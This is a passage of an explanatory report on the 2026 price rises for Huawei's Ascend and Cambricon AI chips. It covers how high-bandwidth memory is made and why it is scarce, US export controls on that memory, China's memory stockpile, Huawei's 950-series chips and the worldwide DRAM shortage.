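# The 2026 price rises for Huawei and Cambricon AI chips

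## What happened, and what an AI accelerator is made of

In September 2026 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, was quoting customers more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,255) for its newest AI accelerator, the Ascend 950DT. An AI accelerator, or card, is a circuit board that carries a processor built for AI calculations and its memory. Two unnamed people gave Reuters the price and said that quotes had risen by 20% to 50% in two months (*China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, 2026). Reuters' sources blamed the cost of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a very fast kind of memory that is short worldwide and that US export rules largely keep from Chinese buyers.

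*Huawei raised prices for its most powerful AI chip by 60%*, a news item relaying a Bloomberg report, cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the price rose by about 60% over the summer and that Huawei could not meet demand. Expensive memory and strong demand can both raise prices. Judging how much the cost of memory could matter requires knowing what is on the card.

### The parts of a card

Engineers use "chip" to mean either a single piece of silicon, also called a die, or the finished package that holds several dies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, divides the package into logic and memory. The logic dies do the arithmetic. A factory cannot make one much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power set two or more side by side. Huawei's 950 series has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each. The Ascend 910C,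 its 2025 flagship, had two of about 665. Epoch AI suspects that Huawei shrank the dies to lose fewer to defects. A larger die is more likely to have a flaw, and the Chinese factory that makes most of the new dies has a less mature process.

The memory sits in stacks next to the logic dies. Both rest on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon that carries dense copper wiring and does no computing. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, count more than 1,000 wires between the processor and a single stack of HBM3E, a recent generation of the memory. The interposer is needed because an ordinary circuit board cannot hold wires packed that tightly. It also adds to the cost, and *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026) notes that packaging becomes more expensive when a design needs a large one.

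The wires also have to be short, so the stacks must sit right at the processor's edge. Patel and colleagues explain that only two of the four edges are free for memory, because the other two carry the connections to the rest of the machine. The only way to fit in more memory is therefore to make the stacks taller.

The package then goes onto a board, or card, which is what a customer buys. A card may offer less than the chip's published specification. Huawei's Atlas 350 card uses the Ascend 950PR, a cheaper chip than the related 950DT. TrendForce, a market research firm, lists the card with 112 GB of memory and a bandwidth, the amount of data the processor can read from memory each second, of 1.4 terabytes per second (TB/s). Epoch AI lists the 950PR chip itself at 128 GB and 1.6 TB/s.

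### How HBM works and why it is hard to make

HBM consists of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, stacked in layers. The manufacturer grinds each DRAM die until it is roughly 30 to 50 thousandths of a millimetre thick, according to TrendForce (2025), and stacks the dies on a base die that handles data moving in and out. Copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias run vertically through the dies, and tiny solder bumps join each die to the next.

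HBM is fast more because it has many wires than because each wire is fast. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives a speed of 1,638 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for one stack of HBM4, the newest generation, and 51 GB/s for a module of LPDDR5, the low-power DRAM common in phones. In the paper's figures, speed also varies considerably between generations of HBM. The last column of this table divides the 950DT's advertised 4 TB/s by the fastest speed of one stack and rounds up.

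| Generation | Introduced | Fastest stack | Largest stack | Stacks needed for 4 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 GB/s | 24 GB | 9 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 GB/s | 24 GB | 5 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 GB/s | 48 GB | 4 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 GB/s | 64 GB | 2 |

Nine stacks is one more than on the Blackwell processors made by Nvidia, the American company that dominates the world market for AI chips. Old HBM2E is therefore of little use to a company that wants to build 950DTs, even if it has many gigabytes of it.

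Making a stack begins with an ordinary memory wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory prints hundreds of dies at once. The factory etches vertical holes, fills them with copper to make vias, thins the wafer, puts bumps on both faces, cuts out the dies and bonds them one above another. At the 2026 Hot Chips conference, the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix named the holes, bumps, thinning and stacking as the hardest steps. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports more than 20,000 vias in an HBM4 part. Thin dies warp and break, and the bonding machines have to place each one to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, sometimes less than one thousandth.

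Small failure rates also compound, because one bad layer can spoil all the good ones bonded to it. Stacking eight memory dies on a base die takes eight bonding steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, about 92% of stacks (0.99 to the eighth power) come out good, according to the simplified formula of Patel and colleagues. With twelve memory dies, the share falls to about 89%. A newcomer is unlikely to start at 99%, and at 95% per step the shares are 66% for eight dies and 54% for twelve. SK Hynix tests every stack before it goes into a package, since a faulty one discovered later would waste space on an expensive interposer.

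HBM needs nearly twice as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary memory, even before any losses in stacking. The vias take up room on every die, and Patel and colleagues found that SK Hynix's HBM3 holds 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, against 0.296 for one of its DDR4 chips. Ma and Patterson calculate that the cost of a gigabyte of HBM rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while the cost of a gigabyte of DDR4 fell 46% between 2022 and 2025. Both changes came before the general surge in memory prices in 2026.

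### Why a slower memory will not always do

For some work, an AI company can avoid most of this trouble by using cheaper memory. A language model handles text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and answers a request in two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on those before it.

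The two stages are limited by different parts of the card. During prefill, the processor fetches a portion of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and applies it to every token of the prompt before fetching the next portion, so arithmetic is the limit. During decode, it must read the weights again for each token. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) estimates that decode takes only about two operations per byte of weights read.

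Memory bandwidth limits how many tokens a second a card can generate for a single request, however fast its arithmetic is. If a model must read 100 GB of weights for each token, a 950DT, at 4 TB/s, takes 25 milliseconds per pass and can generate at most 40 tokens a second. A 950PR, at 1.6 TB/s, takes 62.5 milliseconds and can generate at most 16.

Meanwhile, most of the processor is idle. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech by the Huawei executive Eric Xu presenting the 950 series, gives both chips a top speed of 1,000 trillion operations a second in an 8-bit number format. To run a 950DT at that speed, a program would have to perform 250 operations on every byte it reads. Decode for a single request performs about two, so it uses less than 1% of what the chip can do.

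Operators recover much of the waste by answering many requests together, so that one pass through the weights produces a token for each request. Counting only the weights, about 125 simultaneous requests would bring the 950DT to its arithmetic limit. But each request also has a key-value cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for the conversation so far, and the processor must read that cache again for every token. Requests cannot share caches as they share the weights, because each cache belongs to a separate conversation. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, conclude that this part of decode stays limited by bandwidth however many requests run together. They calculate a cache of 42.9 GB for a conversation of 128,000 tokens with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's openly available model. Adding a cache of that size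 to the 100 GB in the example would lower the 950DT's ceiling from 40 tokens a second to 28. The 950PR does not have enough memory to hold both.

Simulations and measurements agree with the arithmetic. *SPAD* (2025) removed half the computing cores from a simulated Nvidia H100, and decode took only 22% longer. *FengHuang* (2025) found that decode in the Chinese model Qwen3 needs roughly 100 times as much data per calculation as prefill.

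Huawei designed the 950 series around this difference. Xu said that the 950PR and the 950DT use the same logic die with different memory. The 950PR is for prefill and recommendation systems. The 950DT, with 144 GB at 4 TB/s, is for decode and for training new models. Xu described both memories as Huawei's own HBM, and the 950PR's as a low-cost version. Epoch AI doubts that the 950PR has HBM at all, because the memory sits too far from the logic dies in a picture said to show the chip, and because the chip's memory bandwidth is closer to what LPDDR would give. The picture is weak evidence because its origin is uncertain, but the low bandwidth also suggests that the memory isn't HBM. If Epoch AI is right, the two cards differ in their exposure to an HBM shortage as well as in speed.

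A buyer can also make up for slow memory by splitting a model across several cards, which each read their own share at the same time. Two and a half 950PRs have the bandwidth of one 950DT. The extra cards need power, space and a fast network between them, so the saving is smaller than the price of a single card suggests.

### Who makes, sells and buys the cards

Four Chinese chip sellers appear in the Reuters report. Huawei, based in Shenzhen, is the largest supplier among them to ByteDance, TikTok's developer. Cambricon, based in Beijing, is the second largest. Its current flagship chip is the 590, and its next is provisionally named the 690. MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX are smaller rivals, and Iluvatar CoreX is ByteDance's third domestic supplier.

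Designing a chip and manufacturing it are separate businesses. Huawei increasingly gets its logic dies from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Many of the dies in the older 910C reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan, whose processes are more advanced.

The world depends on SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics in South Korea and Micron in the United States for HBM. They held 95% of the overall DRAM market at the end of March 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Soaring Legacy Chip Prices Spark Windfall and Risk Across Supply Chain* (2025). China's main hope for a domestic supply is CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), which China Daily's *Chinese memory chip stocks surge* (2026) describes as the country's largest DRAM manufacturer. CXMT was making large amounts of LPDDR by early 2026, but Epoch AI estimated that its HBM output was still too small to equip hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips.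 Huawei has not said who makes the memory it calls its own.

The biggest known buyers are internet companies that run AI models for their own apps and rent out computing to others. Liu reported in *DeepSeek's New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei* that ByteDance, the retail and cloud group Alibaba and the games and messaging group Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei chips while they waited for a new model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Reuters wrote in April that DeepSeek had tuned that model, V4, for Huawei's hardware. DeepSeek itself plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026).

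### Indicated prices and paid prices

At 250,000 yuan each, those 160,000 cards would cost 40 billion yuan, or about $6 billion. But nobody outside the negotiations knows whether DeepSeek would pay that much. The 250,000 yuan is an indicated price, which a seller quotes before signing a contract. A customer with a very large order may negotiate a lower price, and one who needs early delivery may pay more. Reuters' sources said the size of the increase depended on contract terms, which suggests that there was no single list price.

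The report mixes quoted prices with sale prices. When it appeared, the 950DT was not yet available and Cambricon had not formally launched the 690, so the increases for both are in quoted prices. The 950PR and the 910C were already on the market, and the sources said they were selling for roughly 30% and 20% more, respectively, than in January. The sale prices are firmer evidence, and they rose over eight months, while the quotes rose over two.

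Chinese coverage kept the distinction. *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%* (2026), from the news site 观察者网 (Guancha), used a term that translates as "intended quote". It also reported that Cambricon had told a Chinese newspaper that it had issued no news of a price rise and could not judge where prices would go. That falls short of a denial, since a company can quote individual customers a higher price without announcing it.

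Epoch AI found no authoritative price for the 950DT and assumed around $20,000, little more than half the figure Reuters reported. The first data centre to run the cards opened in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Huawei is a partner in that project, so the cards' cost there may be a poor guide to what an outside customer pays.

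## US limits on memory exports and Huawei's response, December 2024 to 2025

Until the end of 2024, most Chinese companies could buy HBM from South Korea without a US licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, ended this with its rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule took effect on 2 December, and companies had until 31 December to comply with the part on HBM. The Bureau reasoned that a fast processor is of little use without fast memory and that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM, so cutting off the imports would slow China's efforts to make such chips.

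### Which memory the rule covers

The rule controls any HBM stack with a bandwidth of more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre of the area it covers. The Bureau wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded that figure.

The threshold is far from both kinds of memory it separates. HBM2E, the slowest generation in the table above, reaches 461 GB/s, so a stack would have to cover more than 230 square millimetres to fall outside the controls. An LPDDR5 module at 51 GB/s falls outside them if it covers more than about 26 square millimetres (roughly 5 mm by 5 mm), and phone memory packages are much larger than that.

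The Bureau set a limit on density because designers could easily have got round a limit on bandwidth alone by using more stacks, each small and slow enough to pass. The definition also covers memory that departs from the standards of JEDEC, the industry's standards body, so a South Korean company could not avoid the rule by making a non-standard stack for a Chinese customer.

The rule's text restricts HBM2E as well as more advanced memory. Some accounts, including *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe it as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E. Huawei's 910C uses HBM2E, and Chinese firms would have had little reason to hoard that memory if exporting it to them had stayed legal.

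### How it reaches factories in South Korea

Samsung and SK Hynix make HBM in South Korea, where US export law would not normally apply. The United States extends its law to them through foreign direct product rules, which subject a product made abroad to US controls if it comes directly from certain US technology or software, or from a factory whose main equipment does. The December rule placed HBM under an existing foreign direct product rule for advanced computing goods. Hardly any chip factory works without American tools. In explaining a related provision on chipmaking equipment, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that any integrated circuit has passed through at least one American tool.

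A company that wants to send HBM to China must therefore apply for a licence. By default, the Bureau approves shipments to foreign companies' plants in China and refuses shipments to Chinese companies. A seller also needs a licence to ship HBM to another country if it knows the memory is for a company headquartered in China.

The same rule covers software and technology for HBM, and US controls also apply to some of the machines that make it. These equipment controls have more gaps. Epoch AI reviewed each of the tools for stacking chips and found that US rules cover the American company Lam Research's machines for etching through-silicon via holes, but not those of its Japanese rival Tokyo Electron. Most bonding machines are also uncontrolled. Patel and colleagues noted in September 2025 that CXMT could still buy advanced via-making equipment from Japan. Grunewald and Akula (2026) argue in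 *High-Bandwidth Memory* that such policy gaps are helping China catch up.

### What stayed legal, and what changed later

The rule covers HBM shipped separately. If HBM is packaged with a processor and the package's main function is processing, the US limits on processors apply instead. China could therefore keep importing HBM inside foreign chips that were weak enough to meet those limits. The main example was Nvidia's H20, which has far less computing power than the H100 but more memory. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites an estimate that Nvidia sold a million H20s in 2024.

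A licence exception allows exports of slower HBM, with a density below 3.3. The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or an allied country, sell directly to the company that designed the chip, and ship directly to the plant that will package it. If the plant's owner is not from the United States or an approved country, the plant must send the finished chips back to the seller, which counts the stacks inside. If the count differs from the number shipped by more than 1%, the seller must stop shipments until it can explain the difference. The finished chip must also stay under the US limits on processors, which rules out anything as powerful as the 910C.

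A temporary general licence, valid until 31 December 2026, also covers supply chains that run through China. It allows HBM to pass through Chinese plants if the final product is for non-Chinese users outside China, or if the memory goes into goods, such as consumer electronics, that the United States does not control as advanced computing products.

The limits on HBM have changed little since December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security amended and clarified the December rule in January 2025. In February, its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected the control-list entry that contains HBM. The current text of the bureau's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* also dates from February 2025 and keeps the limit of 3.3.

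In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) loosened its policy on some finished processors, including Nvidia's H200. It now reviews sales to buyers in China case by case, rather than presuming refusal, if the processor has a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s and meets other conditions. Chinese companies may therefore be able to buy HBM inside an American processor, although Huawei cannot buy the same memory for its own chips.

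The latest change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The data-centre control does not cover HBM, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule also formally withdrew a Biden-era framework for AI chip exports, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, which the US relies on to control Korean memory.

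### The rush to buy before the deadline

News of the coming limits had circulated for months before December 2024, and Chinese buyers stocked up on memory before they took effect. Patel and colleagues count 11.4 million stacks of HBM that Samsung sold directly to China, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers and routes bring their total to 13 million. Samsung had a reason to sell to China because it had won little business from Western makers of AI chips. Huawei was already on a US trade blacklist, and Patel and colleagues write that other Chinese customers bought the memory and passed it on to Huawei.

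Epoch AI estimates the stockpile at more than 10 million stacks, enough for roughly 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. This estimate adds little independent confirmation, because its detailed calculation also starts from 13 million. The calculation shows how quickly such a stockpile would run out. A 910C uses eight 16 GB stacks, for 128 GB of memory, and the older 910B uses four. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks and that one package in five fails during assembly, which wastes the memory in it.

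| | Stacks |
|---|---|
| Foreign HBM that China acquired before the limits | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share, at 80% | 10.4 million |
| Used in 300,000 910Bs, including losses | 1.5 million |
| Used in 610,000 910Cs, including losses | 6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

With the same losses, 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. This estimate depends heavily on Huawei's share of the stacks. If Huawei received 70%, 1.5 million would be left, enough for 150,000 chips. This partly explains why forecasts of when the stockpile will run out differ. Patel and colleagues expected China to run short by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

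Most of this memory was Samsung's HBM2E in eight-layer stacks, which suited the 910C but was of little use for newer chips. Some more HBM came through the grey market, meaning unofficial channels, often in breach of export rules. Patel and colleagues believed that one such supply had stopped by September 2025 and that others could exist. Epoch AI includes grey-market memory in its model but calls its estimate highly speculative.

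### Foreign parts in Huawei's 2025 flagship

Huawei used most of this memory in the 910C. Epoch AI cites investigators who took 910Cs apart and found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung or SK Hynix. Their findings don't show what share of all 910Cs had the same parts, and some contained logic dies from SMIC.

Huawei also had a stockpile of TSMC dies, which along with memory were the main foreign parts of its flagship chip, the 910C. Epoch AI writes that Huawei evaded US controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies. At two dies per chip, that is enough for 1.45 million 910Cs, close to the 1.6 million that 13 million stacks of memory could equip if none were wasted.

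The number of Ascends Huawei made from them in 2025 is less certain. Patel and colleagues estimate that it made 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs, compared with 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for 2025. Bloomberg's sources gave lower figures. According to Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year*, they said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice the number for 2025, and would produce at most a million Ascend dies in 2025.

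These accounts cannot all be right. The output that Patel and colleagues describe would require about 1.46 million dies, if all the chips other than 910Cs were single-die 910Bs. Bloomberg's figures would allow about 300,000 910Cs and up to 400,000 910Bs. The total number of chips is similar, but the mix differs, and a 910C uses twice as much memory as a 910B. Before losses, the output Patel and colleagues describe would use 5.8 million stacks of HBM in the year, and Bloomberg's would use at most 4 million. If Bloomberg's sources were right, Huawei entered 2026 with more foreign HBM than Epoch AI supposes. Those sources were describing Huawei's internal plans, including dies in inventory and expected losses, while the two research groups worked from outside estimates of supply, so neither side was counting finished chips.

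### The case that memory was the bottleneck

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues argued that SMIC would soon be able to make enough good dies to replace those from TSMC, which they expected to run out within nine months. SMIC's inability to make enough good dies had for years been the usual explanation for China's shortage of AI chips.

They estimated that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would be 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. They calculated that Huawei would need only a small percentage of that to get more than a million dies, and a rough check supports them. Five per cent of 45,000 wafers a month is 27,000 wafers a year. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 whole dies of the 910C's size, which gives 2.2 million dies, and a million would remain even if about half were faulty. SMIC had given Ascends a low share of its capacity because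 small phone chips were easier to make and better business. It could raise that share, and Huawei was building its own factories.

Huawei had no such reserve of memory. Its stockpile of foreign HBM was finite, and Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They estimated that with HBM for every logic die, Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 instead of 805,000, and more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of 300,000.

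The 2025 figure is the more reliable of the two. It implies that the lack of memory reduced Huawei's possible output by a little under a third while the company still had a stockpile to draw on. The 5 million figure depends on SMIC's growth and on how many of its dies would work, neither of which outsiders could observe. Patel and colleagues were also openly arguing for stricter export controls, and a large gap between the two numbers helped their case.

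Their other evidence came from trade talks between the two governments. Chinese negotiators asked the United States to relax its limits on HBM, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or the machines that print advanced chips. That fits the argument, although negotiators also choose requests they think the other side might grant.

Michael Deng, a Bloomberg Economics analyst quoted by IEEE ComSoc, wrote at the end of September 2025 that Huawei would keep relying on stockpiled foreign HBM because China made so little of it. A year later, Epoch AI still considered HBM the main limit on Huawei's production, and expected the weakness of the chips themselves to matter more from about 2028.

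A weakness of the 2026 forecast was its assumption that Huawei would keep putting HBM in all its Ascend chips. Patel and colleagues considered slower memory such as LPDDR but dismissed it as unsuitable for running leading models at scale. Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's 2026 output at several times their figure, with about half of it in a chip that probably has no HBM.

### One processor, two kinds of memory

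Huawei announced that chip later in September 2025, at its customer conference in Shanghai. The company had been secretive about its AI chips, but Eric Xu set out a three-year plan: the 950 series in 2026, the 960 in 2027 and the 970 in 2028. He conceded that a single Ascend chip could not match Nvidia's best processor, and said Huawei would compete by connecting thousands of its chips into one system.

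The plan also depends on much better memory. Epoch AI notes that bandwidth is to rise from 4 TB/s on the 950DT to 14.4 TB/s on the 970, which would require China's memory makers to reach a standard between HBM3E and HBM4 by the end of 2028.

For the 950 series, Huawei named two memories. The 950PR has HiBL 1.0 and the 950DT has HiZQ 2.0.

| | 910C | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's name for the memory | none given | HiBL 1.0 | HiZQ 2.0 |
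| Capacity | 128 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB |
| Bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Planned for | on sale in 2025 | early 2026 | late 2026 |

The two 950 chips share a compute die, so Huawei can decide late in production which one to make, depending on the memory it has available.

Huawei calls both memories HBM without naming a maker, but the bandwidth of HiBL 1.0 supports Epoch AI's suspicion that it is closer to LPDDR. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth, which would be an odd step backwards for a newer chip with HBM. A chip needs at least six of the largest HBM2E stacks to hold 128 GB. Together these can deliver about 2.8 TB/s, and every later generation would deliver more. No standard HBM running at full speed gives as little as the 950PR's 1.6 TB/s at that capacity, but 32 LPDDR5 modules at 51 GB/s each would give almost exactly that.

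The timing supports this. Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT was making very little HBM but a good deal of LPDDR. The chip is also meant for prefill, which suits slow memory.

The evidence makes it unlikely that the 950PR uses the kind of HBM that Huawei had stockpiled, but it doesn't prove that the memory is ordinary LPDDR. The memory could be a first attempt at Chinese HBM, which might run well below the standard speed. Epoch AI also acknowledges that CXMT may have designed a special memory for Huawei, perhaps a hybrid, since a chip with a single supplier doesn't need to follow an industry standard.

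Epoch AI reads Huawei's documentation as giving the 950DT four memory stacks, so each must deliver 1 TB/s of the chip's 4 TB/s. Standard HBM3 stops at 819 GB/s, so HiZQ 2.0 must either match HBM3E speeds or be an unusually fast version of HBM3. Huawei also lists a 96 GB version with the same 4 TB/s. Epoch AI rules out the possibility that this is a 144 GB chip with one faulty stack, because losing a stack would leave 108 GB and 3 TB/s. It thinks the smaller version uses stacks of eight layers instead of twelve. Eight-layer stacks are easier for a newcomer such as CXMT to make.

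Even the smaller version of the 950DT needs 24 GB in each HBM stack, and the stacks in Huawei's stockpile held 16 GB. To make the chip in quantity, Huawei had to find new HBM, either from Chinese factories or on the grey market. If Epoch AI is right that the 950PR uses LPDDR, Huawei could make that chip without new HBM. But LPDDR is a type of DRAM, and DRAM prices were rising worldwide by the end of 2025.

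## The worldwide memory shortage, late 2025 to August 2026

In 2026 Huawei could no longer avoid high memory prices by choosing a cheaper kind of memory. The same few companies make HBM, the DRAM in servers and the LPDDR in phones, and the rush to build AI data centres made all three scarce. Ordinary DRAM prices rose first, and HBM prices followed more slowly because the largest buyers had fixed their prices a year ahead.

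### How AI servers used up the supply

A memory factory can process only so many wafers a month, and the same production lines make HBM and ordinary DRAM, as S&P Global (2026) pointed out in January, so every wafer used for HBM is lost to other memory. According to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), a factory gives up three gigabytes of DDR5, the current standard memory for servers and PCs, for each gigabyte of HBM it makes. In August 2026 a Micron executive expected the ratio to approach four to one with HBM4E, the generation after HBM4, according to TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026). The nearly twofold difference in silicon between HBM3 and DDR4 is smaller because it compares older products and leaves out stacking losses.

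Micron has an interest in making HBM look costly to supply, but independent estimates roughly match its own. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) gives HBM's share of the wafers and of the memory produced. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Year | HBM's share of DRAM wafers | HBM's share of DRAM gigabytes | Wafers per gigabyte, against other DRAM |
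|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 times |
| 2026 (forecast) | 22% | 9% | 2.9 times |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% | 2.9 times |

If the 2026 wafers for HBM made ordinary DRAM instead, total output would be about a sixth higher.

Still, the move to HBM cannot explain the whole shortage. If the total number of wafers stays the same, raising HBM's share from 18% to 22% leaves about 5% fewer for everything else. Some press accounts describe a far bigger shift. Hou, in *Huawei, Xiaomi and Honor raise smartphone prices as memory costs surge*, repeats an estimate that the three big makers moved 70% to 90% of their advanced capacity to HBM, which is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's figures.

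The rest of the pressure came from AI's demand for ordinary memory. AI servers also contain general-purpose processors, which need their own DRAM. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by using other software, create work for conventional servers too. Micron expected data centres to account for more than half of the world's demand for DRAM and flash storage for the first time in 2026, according to its *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026). Even LPDDR, a low-power type of DRAM, ran short, and the big makers could supply only about 60% of what Nvidia wanted for its servers, according to TrendForce's *HBM 2027 Contract Talks Stalled as Prices and Demand Surge* (2026).

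Chinese buyers added to the demand through legal purchases. After the US government cleared Nvidia's H200 for sale to China, customers there reportedly placed $3 billion of new orders within weeks. TrendForce relayed a Korean report that these orders helped set off a surge in HBM3E orders.

Demand for memory grew faster than supply, though perhaps not by much. Output did not fall during the shortage, and in June 2026 Micron expected the industry to ship over 20% more DRAM in 2026 than in 2025. In August, people in the industry told the investment bank Cantor that demand was growing 5 to 10 percentage points faster than supply, as the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*.

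A gap of that size can raise prices a lot, because phones and servers don't work without memory and nobody can quickly make more of it. Prices have to rise until some buyers cut back. Phone and PC makers cut back first, by putting less memory in each device. In March, Micron warned that shortages and other factors could cut the number of phones and PCs sold in 2026 by more than a tenth.

### Why new factories will take years

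On 24 June 2026 Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron's chief executive, told investors that the company expected "tight conditions to persist beyond calendar 2027". He expected supply to improve gradually in 2028, but said Micron did not have "line of sight" to when supply would catch up with demand.

Memory makers used to get much of their growth in output by shrinking the circuits to fit more memory on each wafer. Mehrotra said that each new generation of the technology now adds less, so growth depends on new buildings. These take a long time to build everywhere, which he blamed on a shortage of skilled construction workers, slow permits and the need for more electricity. Micron's first new factory in Idaho should produce its first wafers in mid-2027, and the second factory there should follow in late 2028. The company expects no output from its New York site until 2030. A Korean industry source quoted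 by 권 (2026), in *[수출 1조달러 시대] 수출 42.7%가 반도체…AI가 끌고 가격이 밀었다*, also did not expect much new supply before the end of 2027 or early 2028.

Mehrotra had a commercial interest in predicting a long shortage. Micron kept almost 85 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs in the quarter to May, and was persuading customers to sign five-year contracts, which are easier to sell to people who fear a long shortage. But by the day of the call, customers had signed 16 such agreements, which oblige them to pay for agreed amounts, and Micron expected $22 billion in deposits and other financial commitments under them. Some of those buyers may have been insuring themselves against a shortage they thought was only possible. The building schedules are better evidence, since they rule out much extra supply from Micron before the second half of 2027, whatever anyone expects of demand.

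### Ordinary DRAM: a record rise, then a slower one

Large customers buy most of their DRAM at contract prices, many of which are renegotiated each quarter. Forecasters at first underestimated how far these prices would rise. On 29 October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast increase for that quarter from 8–13% to 18–23%. A later TrendForce report, listed by GII Research, put the increase for server DRAM alone at 43–48%.

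Contract prices then rose 90–95% in the first three months of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices predicted to jump 63% in Q2, NAND up to 75%*. This was the steepest quarterly rise on record. The table shows TrendForce's series beside the average price Micron reported for all its DRAM, though Micron's quarters end a month earlier. The forecasts for the second and third quarters come from TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) and *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026).

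| Quarter | Contract prices, ordinary DRAM | Micron's average DRAM price |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | up 18–23% (October forecast) | up about 20% |
| January–March 2026 | up 90–95% | up by a mid-60s percentage |
| April–June 2026 | up 58–63% (forecast) | up by a low-60s percentage |
| July–September 2026 | up 13–18% (forecast) | |

Together, Micron's three increases more than tripled its average price in nine months. The midpoints of the contract series imply that contract prices slightly more than quadrupled in a year. Both measures are biased, Micron's because its average includes HBM and changes with the product mix, and the contract series because three of its four figures are forecasts.

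The other two makers reported smaller increases for April to June. Samsung's average DRAM price rose by about 45% and SK Hynix's by about 30%, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix’s HBM4 Push Puts HBM, General Memory Pricing* (2026). SK Hynix sells more than half of the world's HBM3E, much of it at prices agreed earlier, which probably held its average down.

By summer the rise in memory prices was slowing, because makers of PCs and phones had reached the limit of what they could pay. TrendForce's *Memory Rally Extends as ADATA Reportedly Sees Q3 DRAM Prices Up 20-30%* (2026) reports that suppliers had still told customers to expect another 20–30% in the third quarter, according to the chairman of ADATA, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules. For phone memory, TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* forecasts a rise of only 8–13%. Ordinary DRAM was therefore still getting more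 expensive while Huawei's quotes for the 950DT were climbing between July and September, but much more slowly than in the winter.

### Why HBM prices moved later

The big memory makers sell most of their HBM on annual contracts. By December 2025, Micron had settled the price and volume of its entire 2026 HBM supply. Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly raised their 2026 HBM3E prices by nearly 20% (Chen, *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly hike HBM3E prices nearly 20%*). The price of ordinary DRAM nearly doubled in the following quarter, which made the HBM3E increase look like a worse deal for the sellers.

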